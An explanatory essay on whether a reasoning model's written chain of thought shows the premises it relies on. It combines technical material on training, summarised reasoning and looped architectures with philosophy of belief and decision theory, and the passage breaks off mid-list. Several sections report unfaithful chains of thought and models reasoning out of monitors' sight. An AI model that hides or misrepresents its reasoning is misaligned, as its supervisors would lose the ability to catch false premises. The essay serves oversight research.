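# Whether a reasoning model's visible chain of thought reveals the beliefs it acts on

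## What is a visible chain of thought, and what could it reveal?

A chain of thought is the text that a language model generates between receiving a task and giving its answer or taking an action. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The technique started in 2022 as a way of prompting ordinary models. Researchers noticed that a model made fewer mistakes on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt included examples of written-out reasoning, or just an instruction to think step by step. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes as the first model trained to produce such text.

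A visible chain of thought looks like a record of someone working through a problem, with statements of fact, estimates, checks and changes of mind. Readers tend to take these as the model's reasons, and whether they are right to do so matters in practice to people who supervise AI systems. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring chains of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. If the chain of thought shows which claims about the world the model relies on, a supervisor can sometimes catch a false one before the model acts on it. Otherwise, a harmless-looking chain of thought falsely reassures the supervisor.

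### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software splits the input into tokens and converts each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer blocks, as Raschka explains in an article on recent model architectures. Each block has an attention module, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feedforward module, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Raschka's example, the small model Nanbeige4.2-3B, has 22 blocks. After the last block, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the end of the text. The process then repeats with the longer text.

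A token the model has written therefore enters the next step in the same way as a token the user typed. *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, has a simple example in which the company's model Claude looks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Claude first divides 1071 by 462 and gets a remainder of 147. On the next line it divides 462 by 147 and gets a remainder of 21, and on the third it finds that 21 divides 147 exactly, so the answer is 21. When Claude writes the second line, the number 147 is already part of its input, so it does not have to calculate that number again.

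Writing also lets a model carry out longer sequences of dependent steps. Its number of blocks is fixed, so it can perform only so many operations in sequence before it must produce a token, and any longer sequence has to pass through the tokens it writes. This gives some reason to expect the text of a hard calculation to contribute to the answer, but not to expect this of every sentence, since a short inference can take place inside the blocks without appearing in the text. Extra tokens can also help without meaning anything. Quanta Magazine mentions an experiment from New York University in which strings of dots could replace readable reasoning.

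A model writes its reasoning and its answer by this same procedure. The blog post *What Is Reasoning* shows this with GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which means that anyone can download and run its parameters. GPT-OSS writes a marker that opens an "analysis" channel, followed by its reasoning, and then a marker that opens a "final" channel, followed by the answer. A separate program finds the markers and sends the reasoning and the answer to different places. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem, and some models write further reasoning between calls to outside tools. Because tokens are chosen randomly, the same model can write different reasoning, with different figures in it, when it receives the same question twice.

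### What the training rewards

A model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then turn it into a reasoning model mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task, a program or another grader checks whether it succeeded, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because there are clear-cut ways to check whether a proof is correct or code runs.

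The simplest version checks only the final answer. If a model writes a false line halfway through a problem but still reaches the right answer, the attempt earns the full reward, and training makes all of it more probable, including the false line. A failed attempt earns nothing, even if the text accurately reports how the model reached its answer. Training this way still puts some indirect pressure on the model to reason well, since a false line will often lead to a wrong answer when the answer depends on it. But that pressure favours text that helps the model succeed, and text can help without accurately reporting how the model got there. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares producing such text to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory. Developers could also grade the reasoning, but a grader who sees only the text can judge whether it is correct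 and well argued, not whether it matches the computation behind it.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Pavel Izmailov, who belonged to Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning might give models an incentive to write faithful chains of thought, but that the chances were "not very high". Kambhampati's laboratory trained a model only on correct reasoning and found that it still sometimes wrote invalid reasoning next to a correct solution. By contrast, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that models reason as a human would, and he attributes a well-known critical result from Apple to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. But the Apple result concerned how well models solve problems, so Bubeck's reply doesn't settle whether their chains of thought describe how they solve them.

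### Raw text, summaries and unwritten reasoning

Most users of the leading commercial models can read only a summary of the chain of thought. In Anthropic's case, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. The three lines about 1071 and 462 are such a summary. No setting returns the raw text, and several recent Claude models may refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer when asked.

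| Models | What an outside user can read |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS and other open-weight models | The raw chain of thought |
| OpenAI's commercial reasoning models, including GPT-6.2 Astra | A summary, if the user requests it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later Claude models, including Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | A summary, if the user requests it |
| Earlier Claude 4 models, up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | A summary by default, when the model reasons |
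| Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 series | A summary, if the user requests it |

The Gemini entry is based on Google's *Gemini thinking*. Google's Japanese documentation, *Gemini の思考*, describes summaries for Gemini 3.8 Flash as well. Some of these companies used to show more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*, and Google once displayed Gemini's raw thoughts. When developers complained about the change to summaries, a Google product manager called it "purely cosmetic", according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. He meant that it did not affect the model's performance, but it makes a considerable difference to anyone who wants to know which claims the model relied on.

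Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. They may well do so, but a study of a model's premises often depends on details that a summary can drop, such as a number, a "probably", or a possibility that the model raised and then ignored. A chain of thought described as "released" may also be a summary. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI had released the chain of thought behind its model's solution of the unit distance problem, an open question in mathematics, but OpenAI had actually published a summary that two human experts rewrote with the help of another OpenAI model. Outside researchers who need the exact words of a chain of thought generally have to use open-weight models or get special access. Developers can read the raw text of their own models' reasoning, and OpenAI monitors that of its models.

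Even the raw text contains only what the model wrote. In September 2026, Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* described safety researchers' alarm at a technique called recurrent depth, or looped transformers, in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same blocks more than once before it produces a token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, for instance, runs its 22 blocks twice, so each token gets 44 rounds of processing. More rounds let a model complete longer calculations without writing anything down.

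Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, but he notes that the reports are unconfirmed. He also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, any increase in unwritten steps per token since that 2023 model has been modest. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) does acknowledge that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reported that Tomek Korbak, a researcher at the company, attributes this to the model's greater intelligence and not to its architecture. A more capable model may simply need to write less, so his explanation is compatible with an observation by Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work*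 (2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that Astra seems able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head".

### An invented example

The following chain of thought is invented. Imagine that a reasoning model is helping a doctor to decide whether a patient needs a further test for kidney disease, and that this is the complete raw text:

> Her results are mostly normal. The chance of kidney disease is about 20%. Missing a case is twice as bad as ordering an unneeded test. I should order the test.

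A proposition is something that can be true or false. Different sentences can express the same proposition, as "her results are mostly normal" and "most of her results are in the normal range" do in this case. To believe a proposition is, roughly, to take it to be true and to be disposed to think and act accordingly. Belief can also come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, so an agent that thinks there is a 20% chance that the patient has kidney disease has a credence of 0.2 that she has it. Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs or credences. For now, the words can stand for whatever in the model plays a similar role.

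A premise is a proposition that reasoning starts from, and a conclusion is the proposition or decision it reaches. In the example, the first three sentences are written as premises and the fourth as the conclusion, but the premises may not have influenced the decision. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning matches what produced the answer.

Researchers can investigate faithfulness by changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes, or by looking inside the model. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, including the vectors that pass from block to block. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular piece of information from those activations. With enough medical cases, for example, they could train a probe to use the activations at the first word of the reasoning to predict whether the model will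 order the test.

The obvious interpretation is that the model in the example has a credence of about 0.2 that the patient has the kidney disease, because it wrote that figure and appeared to use it. This interpretation attributes a premise belief to the model. An agent's premise beliefs are the propositions it relies on as starting points when it works out what to think or do.

The decision suggests a different number. If a missed case is twice as bad as an unneeded test, and nothing else matters, then ordering the test makes sense only when the chance of disease is above one in three. The model decided to order it, so someone who assumes that the model is rational and gives the two errors the weights it wrote down will conclude that its credence is above one third. This second method produces an inferred belief, which is what the agent would have to believe for its conclusion or action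 to be reasonable.

Both methods depend on an assumption that could be false. If the model wrote 20% only because medical writing tends to include such a figure at that point, and the figure made no difference to the decision, then it is poor evidence of what the model relied on. But the model might have relied on the figure and made a mistake in the last step. An observer who assumed that the model reasons well would then infer a belief it never had. The text might also leave out a premise, such as that the test would detect other treatable conditions. The model could then have a credence of 0.2 and still be right to order the test. The four sentences are compatible with all three explanations.

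## What is it to use a proposition as a premise?

In the kidney example, the model wrote that the chance of disease was about 20% and then decided to order a test. It could have written that figure without using it to make the decision. *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (Ross and Schroeder, 2011) gives a precise account of the difference, at least for practical decisions. On this account, an agent treats a proposition as true if it evaluates its options the same way it would conditional on the proposition being true.

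In their example, Renzo has twenty minutes to return a rented DVD. The express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. The Broadway train costs $2 but has an even chance of skipping his stop, and if it does, he will also pay a $5 fine. Renzo compares a certain loss of $3 with an even chance of losing $2 or $7, which averages $4.50, and takes the express. He treats it as true that the Broadway train costs $2, although the fare may have gone up. He does not treat it as true that the train will stop, because he weighs both possibilities.

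Now suppose Renzo also allows for a one in 10,000 chance that the scanner will reject his ticket and he will have to pay twice. His expected losses become $3.0003 and $4.5002, and he still takes the same train. He no longer assumes that the ticket will work, but he acts as he would if he did. We therefore can't infer his premises from his choice alone, so anyone who infers beliefs from decisions needs further assumptions.

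Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, makes a similar point with two baseball fans, Sully and Mack. Each gets a free choice between two bets. Bet A pays $50 if the Red Sox win this year's World Series, and bet B pays $60 if this year's winner is the same team as in 2004. Sully remembers that the Red Sox won in 2004, so he sees that B cannot do worse than A. Mack wonders whether they won in 2005 instead, decides that 2004 is very likely, and concludes that B is probably better. Both take B. If Sully drew a table with a column for each possibility he considered, the Red Sox would have won in 2004 in every column. Weatherson calls such a proposition "taken as given".

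A premise can be about a probability. A model that relies on the claim that a patient has a 20% chance of kidney disease treats that claim as true, but leaves open whether she has the disease. "She probably doesn't have kidney disease" and "she doesn't have kidney disease" are different premises, even when they lead to the same decision.

### Acceptance as a policy

Muñoz (2017) describes a familiar but disputed requirement that one must believe a proposition to take it for granted in working out what to do. L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) distinguishes believing a proposition from accepting it. Cohen defines acceptance as a policy of "deeming, positing, or postulating" a proposition, which means including it among one's premises for deciding what to do or think in a particular context. *The premising machine* (Frankish 2004) starts from this passage. Belief,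 for Cohen, is a disposition to feel that the proposition is true when one considers it, and people can't produce that feeling at will. A tourist who doesn't want to carry an umbrella can't simply decide to believe that it will stay dry, but she can decide to plan her day on that assumption.

In the standard example, as Soter gives it in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, a lawyer believes on the evidence that her client is guilty but accepts for professional reasons that the client is innocent. She may accept this in the courtroom but not at brunch with her friends. Cohen also discussed whether people must accept everything that follows from what they accept. This seems a fair demand on a policy, at least where the consequence is obvious. If the lawyer reasons from her client's innocence, she should be ready to reason from the conclusion that somebody else committed the crime. A person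 can more easily believe something without ever noticing what follows from it.

In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context but not in another where it is just as relevant. He has in mind agents with limited resources who need to coordinate with other people and with their own later actions. Such agents make partial plans, fill in the details over time, and ignore options that conflict with what they have already planned.

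Suppose an organiser has invited twenty people to a meeting and expects one or two to stay away. The caterer wants a number and it would be embarrassing to run out of food, so she plans the room, the lunch and the seating for twenty. If a colleague then offers her an even bet that all twenty will come, she declines. Her evidence hasn't changed, but she isn't being inconsistent, because she accepts the proposition that all twenty will come for the purpose of planning the meeting and not for the purpose of betting.

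Frankish, in *Mind and Supermind*, turned Cohen's idea into a theory of conscious reasoning with two levels of belief. Basic beliefs are non-conscious, come in degrees, form passively and do not require language. Conscious beliefs are all-or-nothing, and people can form them actively, often in words. Frankish argues that to reason consciously is to adopt policies of using certain propositions as premises and then carry them out. A traveller who adopts the premise that the last train leaves at eleven has to keep it in mind, combine it with her other premises and act on the result. Her basic beliefs and desires sustain the policy.

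On Frankish's theory, a person who states a conscious belief is committing themselves to reason in a certain way rather than simply reporting a fact about themselves, so the statement's authority comes from the sincerity of the commitment, not the reliability of a report. *Belief and Knowledge* goes further in claiming that when a juror considers the evidence and makes up her mind that the defendant is guilty, the result is often an intention to think and act on the assumption that he is, rather than a belief. If sentences in a chain of thought work in a similar way, "the chance of kidney disease is about 20%" resembles a decision to calculate with 20%, and a reader can check whether the later steps use that figure. But it would take a further argument to show that a model can commit itself to anything.

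Murphy (2005), reviewing Frankish's *Mind and Supermind* (2004), objects that people are conscious of being more confident of some things than of others, and can feel their confidence in a claim fall as evidence against it comes in. He also thinks the theory is needlessly complicated, because an action can have two competing explanations, one at each level. Ross and Schroeder criticise a later version, in which a person believes a proposition if she is confident that she has adopted the policy of reasoning from it and strongly wants to keep to that policy. They point out that one can be confident of having a policy without having it. On that version, someone could also believe a proposition while certain it was false. The 2004 version, as Murphy describes it, is less exposed to this last objection, because it counts a policy as a belief only if the person has high confidence in the proposition.

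According to Soter, when someone accepts the opposite of what they believe, the belief remains, but the person prevents it from having its usual effects on attention, reasoning and action. She compares this to the way people control an emotion without ceasing to feel it. On this account, the lawyer still believes that her client is guilty while she argues that he is not, so someone who read only her arguments would be wrong about what she believes.

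### Premises that the reasoner does not believe

People reason from propositions they don't believe in at least five kinds of situation:

- In supposition, someone works out what would follow if a proposition were true. A family might suppose that the bridge is closed in order to work out how early they would have to leave.
- In a reductio ad absurdum, someone assumes the opposite of what they want to prove and derives a contradiction. To show that there is no largest whole number, a mathematician assumes that there is one and then adds 1 to it. She thinks the assumption is false from beginning to end.
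- In pretence, someone reasons within a story or a game. A father playing shop with his daughter agrees that each pebble is worth a pound and works out her change.
- In professional acceptance, a role requires the premise, as it does for the lawyer.
- In following an instruction, someone else supplies the premise. A physics student ignores air resistance because the exam question tells him to, and a model plans a visit to a museum on a Monday because the user asked it to assume that the museum would be open.

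These premises differ in whether they guide action beyond the reasoning itself. The mathematician drops her assumption once she reaches the contradiction, and her result does not depend on its being true. The organiser pays for twenty lunches because of her assumption. Bratman distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition and mere pretence because acceptance guides what people do. A model can use a user's assumption in either way. If the user wants a practice exercise, nothing outside the exercise depends on the assumption, but if the model books tickets for the Monday, it has acted on the assumption.

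A written premise that the reasoner doesn't believe can look just like one that it does. "N is the largest whole number" reads as an ordinary assertion, and a reader can tell how the mathematician is using it only from the surrounding lines or a word such as "suppose". The instruction that supplies a premise may be outside the chain of thought, such as in the user's message, so a reader who sees only the chain of thought could mistake the user's assumption for the model's opinion.

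### Belief and rising stakes

If someone can use a proposition as a premise without believing it, belief must involve something more. Ross and Schroeder think belief is, at least in part, an automatic disposition to treat the proposition as true in reasoning. They argue from the limits of human thought. Renzo could be mugged on the train, or the train could be late, but if he considered every possibility, the shop would close before he decided. So he has to treat some uncertain propositions as true. He can't always think first about whether to do so, because that thinking would either rely on its own assumptions or have to consider every possibility. He therefore needs dispositions that work without prior reflection, but he must also be able to override them when a mistake would have very bad consequences.

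On a rival view, to believe a proposition is to have a high enough credence in it to make it rational to act as if it were true in the choices that matter. Ross and Schroeder attribute this view to Brian Weatherson's work from 2005, to Dorit Ganson and, "on a natural reading", to Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath. The credence required rises when a mistake would have worse consequences. Ganson accepts that people may then no longer count as believing the proposition, even though they are as confident of it as before.

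Ross and Schroeder compare the two views with a story about sandwiches. Sarah's friend Hannah has left three in the fridge and told her that the peanut butter one is on the left, the tuna one in the middle and the almond butter one on the right. Sarah can recognise the tuna by sight, but she can't tell the other two apart. In one case, her guest has no allergies and would love an almond butter sandwich. In the other, her guest is a nephew who slightly prefers almond butter to tuna but would die if he ate peanut butter.

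As an invented example, suppose Sarah has a credence of 0.98 that the sandwich on the right is almond butter. Serving tuna has a value of 0, and serving almond butter has a value of 1. If mistakenly serving peanut butter to the guest without allergies is a loss of 4, the expected value of serving the sandwich on the right is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 4 = 0.90, which is better than tuna. If the loss for the nephew is 1,000,000, the expected value is about −19,999, and Sarah should serve him tuna. In general, serving the sandwich on the right is better than serving tuna only if her credence is above L / (L + G), where L is the possible loss and G the possible gain. That threshold is 0.8 for the guest without allergies and about 0.999999 for the nephew.

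Weatherson no longer holds the credence view, because he now thinks belief depends on what goes into deliberation rather than on what can be worked out from its results. On his current account, a person believes a proposition only if she is disposed to take it as given in at least some possible decision. She must also be disposed to answer any question that currently interests her in the same way, and for the same reasons, whether or not she is told to assume the proposition. When Sarah asks herself which sandwich to give the nephew in the kitchen, she answers that it should be the tuna, but if she is told to assume that the one on the right is almond butter, she answers that it should be that one. So by this test she doesn't believe, at that moment, that the sandwich on the right is almond butter.

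| Sarah's situation and choice | Ross and Schroeder's account | The credence view | Weatherson's current account |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allergy; she serves the sandwich on the right, taking it to be almond butter | She believes it is almond butter | She believes it | She believes it |
| Fatal allergy; she stops relying on what Hannah told her and serves tuna | She still believes it, but the danger overrides her disposition | She does not believe it | She does not believe it while she is choosing |
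| Fatal allergy; she serves the sandwich on the right without a second thought | She believes it | She does not believe it, since 0.98 is too low | She believes it |

In the last row Sarah is being reckless. Weatherson describes a similar character, Stubbie, who uses a city street directory even when hiking. He should switch to a better map, but he does rely on the directory, and Weatherson says he believes what it shows. The credence view has difficulty with such people because it defines belief by what would make their actions rational.

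Another of Ross and Schroeder's objections to the credence view is that having a false belief means being wrong, but having a high credence in a false proposition may not. If Sarah has a credence of 0.99 in a proposition that turns out to be false, she can fairly reply that she never took a stand on it and only thought it very probable. Weatherson accepts this objection. Fogal writes in *Reasons and Belief* that someone who fully believes a proposition tends to treat the question as settled and resist reopening it, whereas someone who is merely confident may keep inquiring.

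Ross and Schroeder also argue that a rational person's beliefs shouldn't change just because her preferences do. Suppose the guest without allergies comes to care much less about almond butter, so that the gain falls from 1 to 0.01. The threshold rises from 0.8 to about 0.998, and on the credence view Sarah stops believing that the sandwich on the right is almond butter, even though only the guest's taste in sandwiches has changed.

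Weatherson rejects this principle of stability. He considers Stella, who is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam. She is offered a bet that pays a penny if she is right and kills her if she is wrong, and she sensibly refuses. Ross and Schroeder hold that she still believes that steel is stronger. Weatherson argues that she should then also believe that the bet will win her a penny and do her no harm, and since she would like a penny, her refusal makes no sense. He admits that it sounds odd to deny that she has the belief but finds the alternative worse. Ross and Schroeder could reply that the danger keeps her from using the belief as a premise, so she never concludes that the bet is harmless. Their explanation of belief is also open to question, since *Reasoning simplifying attitudes* argues that acceptance and imagination can simplify reasoning too, and explains this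 by how these attitudes represent things rather than by dispositions.

Both sides agree that Stella isn't relying on the strength of steel when she refuses the bet, but they disagree about whether she has a belief that she is temporarily not using. Which side is right matters little for working out what a model relied on in one chain of thought, but it matters more for predicting what the model will rely on next time. A model that drops a premise in a dangerous case may still have a strong tendency to use it in ordinary ones.

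### Why no text can state everything

Some of what a reasoner relies on can't be written down as another premise. Lewis Carroll showed this in his 1895 dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". Achilles presents two premises from geometry: (A) things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion (Z) is that the two sides are equal to each other.

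The Tortoise accepts A and B but asks Achilles to persuade it that it must accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept C, which is that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C in his notebook. The Tortoise then asks why it should accept Z on the basis of A, B and C, so Achilles has to add D, which is that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise can ask the same question again, however many premises Achilles writes down.

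The usual lesson of the story is that a rule of inference has a different role from a premise. A person who infers Z from A and B takes a step, and she doesn't take it merely by adding a premise that describes it. Philosophers disagree about whether she must also believe that Z follows from A and B, but even if she must, adding that belief as a premise would still leave her needing to infer Z.

The model in the kidney example could have added a rule to order the test only when the chance of disease is above one in three. That would have made its reasoning easier to check, but the model would still have had to apply the rule. It might have written the rule correctly and ordered the test anyway.

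Facts are different, because any particular one can be written down, but there are too many to write them all down. Soter notes that people rely on an indefinitely large number of background beliefs and would never get anything done if they had to consider each one. The model's four sentences don't mention that the laboratory tested the right patient's blood, or that the hospital offers the test for kidney disease. The model may have taken both for granted, or neither may have played any part in its decision. To check the first, someone could tell the model that the laboratory had mixed up two samples and see whether the model still ordered the test.

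## How can a belief be inferred from a decision?

In the kidney example, the model wrote 20% but ordered the test. An observer who assumes that the model is rational will infer from this decision that its credence was above one in three. This threshold follows if the loss is 2 for a missed case, 1 for an unneeded test and 0 for a correct decision. Let p be the model's credence that the patient has the disease. Without the test, the loss is 2 if she is ill, so the expected loss is 2p. With the test, the loss is 1 if she is well, so the expected loss is 1 − p. Ordering the test is better only when 2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3.

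At the model's stated probability of 20%, the expected loss is 0.4 without the test and 0.8 with it. One decision gives only a range of possible credences, but further decisions can narrow it. If the model would stop ordering the test when the loss from a missed case fell to 1.5, which puts the threshold at 2/5, its credence must lie between 1/3 and 2/5.

This calculation assumes the observer knows how bad each outcome would be for the agent. Often nobody has stated this, so the observer has to infer what the agent wants as well as what it believes.

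### Ramsey's bets

In the 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the philosopher Frank Ramsey began with the old idea of measuring a person's credence by the odds at which she will bet. He thought the idea basically sound but inexact, because an extra pound matters less to a rich person and because some people like or dislike betting for its own sake. Ordinary choices can also serve as bets, as in his example of a traveller at a crossroads who thinks she knows the way but could cross a field to ask. If the right road is worth 10 units more to her than the wrong one, and she would accept at most 2 units of trouble to find out which is right, her credence that she has chosen correctly is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.

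*Ramsey's Representation Theorem* explains how Ramsey set out to measure such values without money. He first looked for a proposition that the person considers as likely as not and doesn't care about in itself. Suppose a woman prefers a holiday to a bicycle, but doesn't mind whether she gets the holiday on heads and the bicycle on tails or the other way round. Her credence in heads must then be 1/2. If she would be just as happy with a new coat for certain as with that gamble, the coat's value to her is halfway between the other two. With enough prizes, an observer can build a scale of her values and use it to find her other credences. If she is indifferent between a prize worth 3 and a gamble worth 10 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't, her credence in rain is 3/10. This requires prizes that are worth the same to her whether or not it rains, which excludes prizes such as a picnic.

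Ramsey designed his scale to avoid taking the value of money for granted, although *On rereading Savage* (2021) describes both him and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti as doing so. But he did assume that people choose the option with the highest expected value. If the woman misjudged the gamble, 3/10 would be the wrong figure, and her choice alone would not show the error.

Bets can also reveal credences that don't fit together. *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?* (Parikh, 2007) imagines Carol, who has a credence of 0.3 in X, 0.3 in Y and 0.8 in "X or Y". An opponent who bets $3 on X, $3 on Y and $2 against "X or Y" at the odds these credences imply will take at least $2 from her whatever happens. Carol is unwise, but nothing stops her from accepting the bets. Ramsey's *Probability and Partial Belief* (1929) replaced his earlier psychological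 account of these probabilities with one that treats them as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility.

### Savage's theorem

The American statistician Leonard Savage worked out the conditions a person's choices must meet for an observer to derive credences from them. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) describes a man holding two eggs, one brown and one white, and an observer who wants to know which egg the man thinks is more likely to be good. Savage rejected simply asking the man because he doubted that the answer would be clearly connected to how the man behaves. Instead, the observer offers the man a dollar if he correctly guesses that a particular egg is good, and promises to replace both eggs with good ones in any case. If the man picks the brown egg, he considers it more likely to be good.

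The theorem applies to people whose preferences meet seven conditions. In plain words:

1. The person can rank all her options, and the ranking is consistent.
2. If two options have the same result when some event happens, her preference between them depends only on their results when it doesn't happen.
3. Her preference between two results doesn't depend on which event brings them about.
4. Which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
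5. She prefers at least one result to another.
6. She can divide the possibilities so finely, for example by imagining a long series of coin tosses, that changing the result in any one of them would not reverse a definite preference.
7. If she considers one option at least as good as every result another might have, she considers it at least as good as that other option.

Savage proved that such a person ranks her options by expected utility, using exactly one set of probabilities. Her utilities are fixed too, except for the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale. So if those probabilities are her credences, her choices reveal both her preferences and her credences.

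These conditions are demanding. The theorem needs preferences between acts that nobody could perform, such as one that cures a patient's kidney disease only if she never had it. Gaifman and Liu's *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* reduces this demand. Many people also violate the second condition, which Savage called the sure-thing principle. *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* describes how Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 counterexample challenged even scholars who accepted Savage's general approach. In one version, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests a credence in black below 1/3. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests a credence in black above 1/3, so no single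 probability explains both choices.

Even a perfectly consistent person's preferences can be hard to observe in practice. Savage imagines a man on a hot day who prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a beer. Once he has chosen the swim, an observer can no longer test whether he preferred the shower to the beer, because he would now be choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. One solution is to have him rank all three, then draw two at random and give him the one he ranked higher. Savage also lets the observer ask what someone would do in a situation, rather than how probable they think something is.

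Even when all the conditions hold, the probabilities in the theorem need not be the person's actual credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* credits this objection to Lyle Zynda and to Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg. Zynda showed that a different measure of belief, combined with a different decision rule, can predict the same choices. *Notes to Decision Theory* replies that expected utility still seems to be the best explanation of those choices, which is reasonable when choices are the only evidence. But the kidney model also wrote down a probability, so the best explanation has to account for both that figure and the decision.

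### Charity and the intentional stance

Ramsey and Savage assumed that the person understands the offers. The American philosopher Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could start without a shared language. Whether a speaker accepts a sentence depends on what it means to him and on what he believes, and at first the interpreter knows neither. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson answered with a principle of charity, by which the interpreter should look for meanings that make the speaker consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards.

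In one of Davidson's examples, a man watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl. The two boats differ in the position of a small mast near the stern. If the man has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently and has made no mistake about the boat. Davidson thought interpreters had to be charitable, because a creature that seemed wrong about nearly everything would give them no reason to think it had beliefs at all. He later added a decision theory like Ramsey's to work out beliefs, desires and meanings together.

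In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl. Under Lewis's principle of charity, the interpreter should attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have given his life history, including any mistakes his evidence would naturally lead him to make. This leaves more room for false beliefs than Davidson's principle does. Lewis also requires those beliefs and desires to give Karl good reasons for what he does. These two requirements can conflict. If the kidney patient's results support a probability of 20%, the interpreter should attribute a credence of 0.2 to the model, but the model's decision is reasonable at the stated costs only if its credence is above 1/3.

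Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a strategy for predicting something's behaviour by treating it as an at least somewhat rational agent that believes what it ought to, given its purposes, information and abilities. Wilder, who writes about the psychology of language models, summarises Dennett's view as holding that something has beliefs if observers can predict its behaviour well in this way. Someone playing against a chess computer can often predict its next move by looking for the best one, without knowing anything about its code.

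The strategy works less well when someone makes a mistake. Dennett described a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and gives 11 cents change. The boy might think that 25 minus 12 is 11, that a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that the price is 14 cents. Dennett thought that assuming rationality doesn't identify one false belief in such cases, and that the observer may have to look at how the system works instead. Parikh described a similar case, in which a woman who hates getting wet says it is raining but leaves her umbrella at home. She may be irrational, lying or unsure what the words mean.

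### Three explanations of the kidney decision

An observer can explain the model's decision by revising their assumptions about its credence or about how bad it considers each outcome, or by attributing the decision to an error. The table illustrates each explanation with invented figures.

| Explanation | Credence | Cost of a missed case | Cost of an unneeded test | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with the test |
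|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is more confident than it wrote | 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A missed case matters more to it than it wrote | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| It made an error | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the model might have treated a missed case as worse than an unneeded test but failed to account for how likely each is. All three explanations would lead the model to order the same test for the same patient.

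A rational model orders the test when the odds of disease, multiplied by the ratio of the harm of a missed case to the harm of an unneeded test, exceed 1. A credence of 0.2 means odds of 1/4, so the model orders the test only if a missed case is more than four times as bad as an unneeded test. The decision shows only whether the product exceeds 1, so a lower credence can always be offset by a higher harm ratio.

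### Why behaviour can't settle the matter

The same decision can be rational under opposite beliefs if the desires behind it are also opposite. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat her only if he has two particular cards. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in, and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will.

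The problem becomes much worse once the observer allows for irrationality. Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's biases and mistakes. Even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, as they assume, any reward function fits the behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward function and produce the same behaviour regardless. The kidney model could have a reward function that favours leaving every patient undiagnosed and a planner that makes it order exactly the tests it does order.

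This sounds like a needlessly contrived explanation, and the obvious response is to prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. They give three absurd combinations that fit any behaviour:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner simply produces the behaviour.
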